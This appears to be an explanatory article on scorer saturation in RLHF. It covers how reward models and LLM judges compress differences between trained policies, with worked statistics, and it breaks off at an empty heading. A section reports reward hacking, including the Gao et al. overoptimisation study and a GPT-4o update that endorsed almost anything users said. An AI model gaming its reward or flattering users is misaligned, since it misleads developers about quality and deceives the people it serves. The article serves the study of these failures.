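# Scorer saturation: how a weak evaluator hides differences between trained policies, and how to detect it before training

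## What a scorer is and what it is used for

Scorer saturation occurs when an automatic grader gives nearly the same score to a language model's good and bad outputs. Developers use automatic graders while training a model, and often again to compare the trained models. A saturated grader can leave a model with little to learn from, and it can make two models look alike when one is plainly worse. In either case the developer sees two nearly identical averages and can't tell from them alone which problem occurred.

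### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its outputs, researchers call a language model a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a model that receives a prompt and produces a distribution over outputs, meaning that it assigns probabilities to the possible responses. The distribution matters because two policies may both be capable of giving dangerous instructions but differ a good deal in how often they do so, and only a large sample of responses shows that difference.

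Reinforcement learning shifts a policy's distribution over responses in small steps. The policy generates responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. In chess the score comes from the rules, and in much of mathematics it comes from a known answer. No such rule or answer determines whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as the core problem of the field: nobody can write human preferences as a precise formula to optimise, so data about preferences have to serve as a proxy.

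Why not simply ask people for every score? Mostly because of the quantity. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch of 1,024 at each step, which comes to more than a million scores for a single policy. Even for the much smaller task of evaluating finished models, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, call sole reliance on human raters "neither practical nor efficient". So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a model to them, and let that model score everything else. (The judgements are noisy to begin with: the crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed with one another at rates a little under 70%.)

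The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally they optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. Razin and colleagues write the final step as the maximisation of

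$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_{\rm RM}(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response sampled from the policy $\pi$, and $r_{\rm RM}(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term measures how far the policy has moved from the initial model $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. Razin and colleagues also posit a ground-truth reward $r_{\rm G}$, the unknown quantity that developers want to raise. It does not appear in the formula, so what people want can influence the policy only through $r_{\rm RM}$. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that the reward model plays the role that the environment plays in classical reinforcement learning. But developers have to learn this environment from data, and they may learn it badly.

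### Reward models, cost models and judges

A scorer, in the sense used from here on, is any model that gives a response a number or a verdict. Reward models are the classic kind. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns from many such pairs. The link between choices and scores is a probability model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, then

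$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero between the scores corresponds to a 50% chance that the annotator prefers $y_c$, a gap of 2 to about 88%, and a gap of 4 to about 98%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

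averaged over the pairs. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Only differences enter the formula. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to all scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 5 has no meaning on its own. One can go slightly further: since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant could even vary from prompt to prompt without any effect on the loss. A reward model therefore has no built-in point at which a response becomes acceptable.

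For safety that is awkward, because developers want a line between harmful and harmless. There is also the difficulty that safety and helpfulness pull apart. Asked how to become a serial killer, a model can give a thorough plan or a refusal, and the plan is the more "helpful" of the two. Dai and colleagues dealt with both problems by having crowdworkers rank each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label every response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. From the helpfulness rankings they trained an ordinary reward model. From the rest they trained a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores, with the loss

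$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,C(x,y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l\,C(x,y_l))\big]$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, while $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The remaining terms push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so that zero marks the boundary between the two. The model card for PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, a released version of this scorer, includes a sample output in which a friendly reply to "hello" has a cost of −7.66. During training, Dai and colleagues then maximised the reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

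The third kind of scorer is the judge, a language model or classifier that grades a response, compares two responses or checks one against a criterion. Liu and colleagues mainly used grading, on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 9. To get a finer training signal, they averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so a judge with 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 yields 8.4. They preferred grading to comparison largely because comparison needs far more computation during training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that check criteria. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a weighted list of requirements. The judge receives the prompt, the response and a single requirement, and returns a yes or no (or a probability of yes). The score is the weighted sum of these answers. Unlike a comparison,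 this method records which requirements the response failed.

The literature doesn't always distinguish between these kinds. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use "LLM-judge" for reward models too. In practice, the kinds differ mostly in cost and convenience. According to Lambert, prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, but they are cheaper to set up, and developers use them widely in both training and evaluation.

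### Training reward and measurement

A scorer may be good enough for training but not for evaluation, or the reverse. When it supplies the reward in training, it has to distinguish between one policy's responses to the same prompt, because the training algorithm selects among them. Evaluation requires it to distinguish between the finished policies, usually by their average scores over many prompts.

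Careful experiments separate the scorer used to train a policy from the scorer used to measure it. Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models for each of three rounds of policy training, but measured the resulting policies with another pair of "unified" models, fitted to data from all the rounds, and with ratings by GPT-4 and by people. On the human labels, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% after the last round. Xie and colleagues held the starting policy and the training set-up fixed, changed only the judge that supplied the reward, and used GPT-4o to score every trained policy. The starting policy scored 0.232 and the trained ones scored between 0.506 and 0.643. Because the evaluator was the same throughout, the differences among the trained policies must come from training, apart from chance variation between runs.

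Separation of this sort can also be partial. Anthropic split a set of preference data in two, trained a preference model on each half, trained a policy against one of the models, and scored the policy with both. This catches errors specific to one half of the data but misses any that the annotators introduced into both.

A scorer too weak for training can make policies really alike, because each of them learns little and stays near its starting point. A scorer too weak for measurement leaves the policies as different as they were and only makes them look alike. The combinations are these:

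| | Measurement separates good from bad | Measurement does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Training reward separates good from bad** | Policies can differ, and the difference shows | Policies can differ, and the comparison hides it |
| **Training reward does not** | Policies may be alike, and the comparison shows it correctly | Policies may be alike, but the comparison would look the same if they were not |

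When one scorer is used for both jobs, a single weakness in it puts the developer in the bottom right-hand cell, where equal scores provide almost no evidence about the policies.

### Saturation, compression and null results

A scorer is saturated when most of its scores lie at or near one end of the scale, so that further differences in quality barely change them. In *GRRM*, a study of machine translation, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use "score saturation" for the most common form, in which a judge gives identical top marks to translations of clearly different quality. To gauge how often this might be happening, they counted the translations that received the maximum score. On seven test sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it to 28–64% of translations when it graded each alone, and to 22–40% when it graded the candidates for one sentence together. For DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 19–47%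 to 3–13%.

A judge may give many top marks because the translations are excellent, so a high share of them does not by itself establish saturation. Yang and colleagues observed that human scores also often cluster near the ceiling when candidates are picked at random, and they chose their groups of candidates to avoid this. Grading side by side may also simply lead a judge to spread its marks. Agreement with a known order is better evidence. In a test on difficult sentences, each pair contained an expert's translation and the best of four attempts by a model. Gemini ordered 51% of pairs correctly when it graded each translation alone and 89% when it graded the two together. Ties counted as errors, including those where both translations got full marks. A larger judge does not guarantee less saturation, since Xie and colleagues report that the larger versions of their judge gave more saturated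 rewards than the version that trained the best policy.

Compression is any process that makes the difference between two policies' scores smaller than the difference in their quality warrants. Saturation is one cause. A judge that misses many harmful responses also compresses the difference, even when its scores are nowhere near the end of the scale, and the amount can be calculated. A null result is a comparison that finds no statistically detectable difference, whether because the policies are alike, the scorer compresses their difference, or the sample was too small.

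### Easy prompts and reward hacking

Scores can be flat because the problems are too easy, even if the scorer is perfect. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) calls a problem saturated when the policy almost always solves it. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. It is 0.5 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and about 0.1 for one that it solves 99% of the time. When the responses are equally good, harder problems would make the scores differ, but a better scorer would not. Prompts can also become saturated as the policy improves. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a training run in which this had happened to 443 more prompts by step 80.

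Having a better grader, such as a careful person, grade the same responses can distinguish an easy prompt from a saturated scorer. If that grader also finds no difference in quality, the prompt is easy. Rubrics produce a case in between. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports a run in which every response scored at least 0.8 in about 75% of the groups of responses, and attributes this to a fixed rubric that the improving responses had already satisfied. The scores were correct according to the rubric, so the scorer was at fault only if the responses still differed in important ways that the rubric left out.

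A scorer can also have the opposite fault and give different scores to equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) documents this in reward models and finds that it too can lead to bad policies, so more variation in scores does not always make a scorer better.

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls because the policy has found features that the scorer rewards and people do not want. The classic demonstration is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), whose set-up Lambert describes in *Lecture 9*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human preferences to label training data for smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored them with both. The small models' scores rose throughout, while the gold score peaked and then fell. The same problem appeared in a public product in April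 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that would endorse almost anything a user said, then withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards in training. Offline benchmarks had looked good, but no evaluation before release tracked sycophancy.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise, and defines hacking as growth of the average bias during training. The true reward has full weight in this model, but in a saturated scorer its weight has shrunk towards zero, whether or not there is also a bias for a policy to exploit. Razin and colleagues make a similar distinction. Low accuracy, meaning that the reward model often ranks responses in the wrong order, exposes training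 to hacking. Low variance in the rewards makes training slow, even if every ranking is correct.

The two failures can still occur together, because hacking can cause saturation. Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that grade without first reasoning in text, and most policies eventually received the highest possible score, 9, from the judge used to train them. Scores from a separate, stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, had fallen severely for all of them by the end of training. These scores peaked higher and fell later when the training judge was larger. Comparing the final policies using only their training judges would have produced mostly 9s.

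## How a scorer shrinks the difference between two policies

Compression is easiest to calculate for a judge that answers yes or no, because two numbers describe all its errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. These numbers and the true rates of harm are enough to calculate, with simple arithmetic, the difference that a developer will see between two policies. Continuous scores need a little more mathematics, and a difference can remain easy to detect even when the scorer shrinks it almost to nothing.

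### A judge that answers yes or no

Suppose that policy A gives a harmful response 20% of the time and policy B 10% of the time. A judge with sensitivity 0.40 and specificity 0.95 checks 1,000 responses from each. For policy A, the judge flags 80 of the 200 harmful responses and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 harmless ones, for a total of 120. For policy B, it flags 40 of the 100 harmful responses and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so more than half of its 85 flags are false alarms. The developer sees rates of 12.0% and 8.5%, a gap of 3.5 percentage points when the true gap is 10.

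To get the general rule, write $\theta$ for the true rate of harm, $\mathrm{Se}$ for sensitivity and $\mathrm{Sp}$ for specificity. Flags come from harmful responses that the judge catches and from harmless ones that it gets wrong, so the observed rate is

$$p=\theta\,\mathrm{Se}+(1-\theta)(1-\mathrm{Sp})=(1-\mathrm{Sp})+(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,\theta$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same line for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. If the judge has the same error rates on both policies, the constant $1-\mathrm{Sp}$ cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

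$$p_A-p_B=(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

The attenuation factor is $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 0.35 here, so the measured difference is 35% of the true difference. A judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often has a factor of zero, so its scores carry no information about the difference.

The same line also shows how the judge changes each policy's rate. With this judge, a policy that was never harmful would score 5% and one that was always harmful would score 40%, so all scores fall within a 35-point range. As Lee and colleagues point out, an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. In this example, the measured rate equals the true rate at about 7.7%. Both policies' true rates are above that, so the judge understates both, and it understates policy A's by more because A's true rate is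 higher.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much a judge shrinks the difference between two policies. The judge correctly classifies 84% of policy A's responses and 89.5% of policy B's. A judge that never flagged anything would correctly classify 80% and 90%, making it more accurate on policy B even though it shows no difference between the policies.

### What the shrinkage costs in responses

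A smaller gap takes more responses to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

responses from each policy, where the constant follows from the 80% and the 5%. With perfect labels the rates are 20% and 10%, and $n$ is about 196. With the judge's 12.0% and 8.5% it is about 1,175. The shrunken gap alone would multiply the sample by $1/0.35^2$, or about 8, but rates nearer zero also vary less from sample to sample, and the net result is a factor of 6. A developer who planned for 196 responses and trusted the judge would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting that policy A is twice as harmful as policy B.

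Most of the extra responses the developer needs in this example are due to missed harm. If the judge kept its sensitivity of 0.40 but raised no false alarms, the developer would need about 550 responses per policy. If it caught every harmful response but still raised false alarms at the same rate, about 270 would be enough.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use software to extract outcomes from patient records. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial with 2,512 participants in which a language-processing classifier would measure the outcome. With no misclassification, the trial had 80% power to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The detectable difference rose more than proportionally as sensitivity or specificity fell, but stayed under 10 points even when both were 80%. This is consistent with the attenuation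 factor of 0.6 in that case, which gives 5.4 / 0.6 = 9 points.

If a judge errs equally on two policies, its errors can hide a real difference between them but will not create a false one, except by chance. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* makes the same point about epidemiology, where equal error reduces statistical power but, in the simple case, should not raise the rate of false positives. The paper treats a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9 as realistic in many areas of its field, so the judge in the example is not unrealistically bad. A clear difference in such a judge's scores is still decent evidence of a real difference, but a null result may be very weak evidence that the policies are alike. This holds only when the error rates are the same for both policies, and they often are not.

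### A score that flattens out

Suppose each response has an underlying quality $z$, which can be any number, and the scorer outputs $\sigma(z)$, the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, which lies between 0 and 1. A response of quality 0 scores 0.500 and one of quality 1 scores 0.731, a gap of 0.231. Responses of quality 4 and 5 also differ by one unit, but they score 0.982 and 0.993, a gap of 0.011, which is about twenty times smaller.

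For small differences the slope of the curve gives the shrinkage:

$$\Delta s\approx\sigma(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\Delta z$$

The slope is 0.25 at $z=0$ and about 0.018 at $z=4$. It shrinks the difference between policies as the attenuation factor does for a yes-or-no judge, but it depends on where the policies fall on the curve. The same scorer may easily separate two mediocre policies but barely separate two good ones, so a comparison that worked early in a project can stop working because the policies have improved. Some judges seem to operate mostly on the flat parts of the curve. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of these scores were close to 0 or 1, and they correlated worse with reference ratings than ordinary grades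 did.

A squash like this usually doesn't produce null results on its own. The curve always rises, so the better of two responses keeps the higher score. The squash also shrinks the spread among one policy's responses by about as much as it shrinks the gap between policies, and a significance test compares the gap with the spread. If the responses within each policy differ by a few thousandths, a gap of 0.011 is large. A test that uses only the ranks of the responses gives exactly the same result with $\sigma(z)$ as with $z$. *Under my umbrella*, a paper on rating scales, observes that values stacked at either end of a bounded scale necessarily have a smaller standard deviation. A raw difference of 0.1 near the end of a scale may therefore be a statistically bigger effect than the same difference in the middle.

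The one real exception concerns averages. Suppose that half of one policy's responses have quality 0 and half have quality 6, while all of another policy's responses have quality 2.5. The first policy has the higher average quality, 3 against 2.5. After the squash, it averages 0.749 and the second averages 0.924, because the score rises only a little between quality 2.5 and 6 but drops a lot between 2.5 and 0. If the second policy's responses had quality 1.09 instead, the two average scores would be equal, even without noise. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, prove the general result for surveys of happiness, that when the cumulative distributions of two groups cross, some order-preserving transformation reverses the ranking of their averages. This can happen when an erratic policy is compared with a consistent one. A plot of all the scores would reveal the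 problem in this example, since the first policy's scores would form two clumps.

### Noise, clipping and rounding

A null result requires something that stays the same size while the signal shrinks, such as random error in the judge's scores. Suppose the judge adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score after the squash, and ignore for now that this could push a score above 1. The judge would rank a response of quality 1 above one of quality 0 more than 99.9% of the time, but it would rank a response of quality 5 above one of quality 4 only about 56% of the time. If all of one policy's responses had quality 4 and all of the other's had quality 5, the developer would need just over 300 responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

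Judges of this sort are noisy. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings for each response at a sampling temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are.) The steadiest judges' ratings matched their own most frequent rating 70–80% of the time, and the least steady judges' ratings did so only 40–50% of the time. The scores also clustered near the top of the 1-to-10 scale. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave an average of between 7 and 8 even to the responses that the dataset marked as the worse of a pair. When good and bad responses score about a point apart, a rating that moves by a point from run to run can hide the difference.

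Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of judges for research-level mathematics, averaged 64 runs for each solution with its GPT-OSS judges. Setting the temperature to zero takes less compute. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of language models as essay graders, found that temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. Neither method makes a score more correct, and setting the temperature to zero also rounds the score, because the judge always returns its most probable grade. If a judge gives one response a 90% probability of an 8 and a 10% probability of a 9, and gives another response 60% and 40%, both get an 8.

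Clipping and rounding can create null results even without noise, since they make unequal scores equal. Consider two policies whose responses have average qualities of 4 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the scorer reported quality directly, about 16 responses from each policy would be enough to tell them apart. If it instead reports every quality above 4 as 4, half of the weaker policy's responses and 84% of the better one's receive the maximum. The gap between the averages falls from 1 to 0.32, and the developer needs about 32 responses from each policy. With a cap of 2, the shares at the maximum are 98% and 99.9%, and the gap is 0.008. The developer then needs roughly 700 responses from each policy, because only the rare responses with quality below 2 provide any information.

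Rounding does the most harm when the scores have already bunched up at one end of the scale. To one decimal place, 0.500 and 0.731 become 0.5 and 0.7, which preserves most of the difference. But 0.982 and 0.993 both become 1.0, as does the score of every response with a quality above about 2.94. If the developer had rounded $z$ before the squash, even to whole numbers, 4 and 5 would have stayed distinct.

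### Which losses a developer can undo

The causes of compression differ in what a developer can do about them afterwards.

| Cause | Effect on two responses of unequal quality | What brings the difference back |
|---|---|---|
| Squashing | The scores move closer together but keep their order | The raw scores, or ranks |
| Clipping and rounding | The scores become identical | Only the scores from before the clipping or rounding |
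| Noise | The order of the scores becomes unreliable | Repeated runs, or more responses |
| Blindness to the relevant property | The scores never depended on the difference | Nothing in the scores; only another scorer or human labels |

The function $\log\big(s/(1-s)\big)$ undoes a logistic squash. Applied to 0.982 and 0.993, it gives 4.00 and 4.95, close to the original 4 and 5. With scores rounded to two decimals, it gives 3.89 and 4.60. If a developer stores the scores to only one decimal place, both become 1.0, the formula divides by zero, and the original difference can't be recovered.

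When a judge gives whole-number grades, the scores before rounding are the probabilities it assigned to each grade. Girrbach and colleagues averaged the grades, weighted by these probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did for their training rewards. They then tested whether this average ordered pairs of responses better than the grades themselves. For most judges it did as well or better, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. However, Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, didn't follow the modified prompts, and the probabilities from Qwen3 14B were poorly calibrated. In both cases, a simple classifier trained on the judge's internal activations still recovered useful information about quality, but only developers with access to a judge's internals can use this option.

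A finer grading scale helps only if the judge can tell the responses apart. Girrbach and colleagues also counted how often each judge gave the higher grade to the response that GPT-4 preferred, once on a scale of 1 to 5 and once on a scale of 1 to 10. For Llama 70B, the finer scale cut ties from 42.5% to 27.1% of pairs. Correctly ordered pairs rose by 11.1 points and wrongly ordered ones by 4.3, so nearly three quarters of the net drop in ties became correct orderings. The coarse scale had been hiding real distinctions that Llama could make. For InternLM2.5 20B, ties fell much further, from 69.0% to 33.8%, but correct and wrong orderings rose almost equally, by 17.4 and 17.8 points. The finer scale seems to have mostly replaced this judge's ties with guesses. GPT-4's preferences are an imperfect standard, and the two scales used different prompts, but the contrast between the judges is large.

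Blindness is the serious case because extra decimals and repeated runs don't help. A judge that can't tell a safe dose of a drug from a lethal one still won't separate a policy that gets doses right from one that doesn't. A sensitivity of 0.40 doesn't show by itself whether a judge is blind. One judge might have that sensitivity because it computes a sensible harm score but applies too high a threshold, in which case its unrounded scores would still distinguish many of the harmful responses it passed from harmless ones. Another might flag 80% of blatantly harmful responses but flag subtly harmful ones no more often than harmless ones. Its sensitivity would be about 0.40 on a policy whose harmful responses are half of each kind, and changing its threshold would not help.

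Dividing the observed 3.5-point difference by 0.35 gives the true difference of 10 points, but it also enlarges the sampling error by the same factor, so it recovers none of the lost statistical power.

### When the judge errs differently on each policy

The second of those judges can even reverse the difference between two policies. Suppose it flags 80% of blatantly harmful responses, no subtly harmful ones and 5% of harmless ones. Policy A's output is 10% blatantly harmful and 10% subtly harmful, while policy B's is 10% blatantly harmful and otherwise harmless. The judge flags 12.0% of policy A's output (8% blatant harm and 4% false alarms) and 12.5% of policy B's (8% and 4.5%). Policy A therefore looks slightly safer, although it produces twice as many harmful responses. The judge's sensitivity is 0.40 on policy A and 0.80 on policy B, a difference that a single sensitivity figure would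 have concealed.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the general formula. Take policy B as the baseline, and let $\Delta\mathrm{Se}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{Sp}$ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on policy A minus those on policy B. Then

$$p_A-p_B=(\mathrm{Se}_B+\mathrm{Sp}_B-1)(\theta_A-\theta_B)+\Delta\mathrm{Se}\,\theta_A-\Delta\mathrm{Sp}\,(1-\theta_A)$$

The first term is the attenuated difference. The other two are bias, and they don't depend on whether the policies differ. When harm is rare, the last term is the greater risk, because $1-\theta_A$ is close to 1. For example, two policies might both be harmful in 10% of responses, while the judge wrongly flags 5% of one policy's harmless responses and 9% of the other's, perhaps because the second discusses risky subjects more openly. The observed rates would then differ by 3.6 points, about the same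 gap that the judge in the first example produced from a real difference of 10 points.

When the true difference between two policies is small, a small inconsistency in how the judge scores them can hide or reverse it. In Schultzberg's example, a good judge has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, and a new version of a product raises the share of good outputs by 2 percentage points to 65%. If the judge is 3 points less sensitive to good outputs in the new version's style, the measured share falls by 0.25 points. Testing on more tasks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. A developer who knew only that the error rates differed by at most 3 points could conclude only that the true change was between −3.8 and +3.2 points.

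*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents the same thing with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large recognized 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning as correct, but only 75% of Gemma 3's. In mathematics, the models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but both judges gave Qwen a lead of about 4 points.

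In the engineering part of Fiedler's study, Mistral Large's scores inflated Gemma 3's lead from 1.2 points to 9.3. In law, its scores gave a lead of 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, but only because two large errors happened to cancel. It put the models' accuracies at about 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The judge's attenuation factors were only 0.14 and 0.18, so with the same error rates for both models, it would have shrunk the difference to about half a point.

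These judges had an unusually hard job because they had to assess reasoning without the answer, and the two models come from different developers. Two policies trained from the same starting model are probably more alike, so a judge's error rates on them may well be closer. Reinforcement learning works against this, however, because a policy trained on a judge's scores moves towards whatever the judge rewards, including harmful responses that the judge fails to flag. If the developer then uses the same judge to compare the trained policy with its starting point, the judge's sensitivity will tend to be lower for the trained policy. Schultzberg also mentions that language models tend to favour their own outputs, which is another source of unequal error.

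Error can also differ between policies simply because one is better, as Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading suggests. Twelve language models graded 977 Portuguese essays, each three times, on the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Much of their error came from grading too leniently or too harshly. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below. Such an offset cancels when one judge scores both policies, but not if the judge changes in between. Scores for the same essays fell by 133 points on average from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next.

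The audit also found an offset that varied with the quality of the essay. The judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. This would shrink the difference between weak and strong essays by up to 278 points, with the loss at both ends of the range and no pile-up of scores at the maximum to make it visible. Sunkavalli calls the figures upper bounds because human scores contain errors as well. The essays with the lowest human scores include many that the human grader happened to underrate, and any second grader would tend to score those higher. The reverse holds for the essays with the highest human scores.

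To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two people had graded independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the second person's. The compression remained on two of the sets for all 11 judges tested. It was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives, where most of the judges exaggerated the difference between weak and strong writing.

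## What happens when a saturated scorer supplies the training reward

When a scorer supplies the training reward, compression affects the policy itself as well as the developer's view of it. How much it affects the policy depends on the algorithm, because some rescale the scores before using them.

### Why equal scores teach nothing

Policy-gradient methods are the usual algorithms for the last step of RLHF. They adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For a single prompt $x$, and leaving out the KL penalty, that direction is

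$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's responses to $x$. The last factor is the change in parameters that makes response $y$ more probable, and the bracket before it determines how strongly to apply that change, and with which sign. If every response scores 0.99, every bracket is zero and the policy doesn't move, even if some of the responses are much better than others. If the scores differ slightly, the brackets are small and so is the gradient.

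Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance of a response's score from $\bar r$. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the scorer, since responses that the policy almost never gives contribute almost nothing. It also depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas accuracy, the share of pairs that the scorer ranks correctly, depends only on the order of the scores. A logistic squash therefore greatly reduces variance without changing accuracy. For the same small spread in quality, reward variance is about 200 times smaller near quality 4 than near quality 0.

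Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the average reward has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;c\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)}[r_{\rm RM}(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network, but not on the variance. The bound applies to the ground-truth reward as well as to the reward model's own scores. A 200-fold drop in variance makes the minimum time about six times longer, and a thousandfold drop makes it ten times longer. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the policy can't leave the flat region fast. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very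 small steps. It also gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore still improve a policy very slowly. This happens when it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce, even though the tiny differences are in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove this for simplified policies in which each response has its own adjustable parameter. In the same setting, a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise the true reward quickly if it gives a clearly higher score to one good response that the policy already produces occasionally. They also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. None of this applies to best-of-N sampling, where the developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order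 of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

With a KL penalty, a flat reward also changes where training ends. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

When $\lambda=0.05$ and the initial model gives two responses equally often, the optimal policy gives the better one about 100 times as often if their qualities are 0 and 1 (squashed scores 0.500 and 0.731). If their qualities are 4 and 5, it gives the better one only 1.25 times as often, however long training lasts. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant can offset a shrinkage in score differences that is uniform across prompts, but not one that affects some prompts more than others.

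### An accurate reward model that taught slowly

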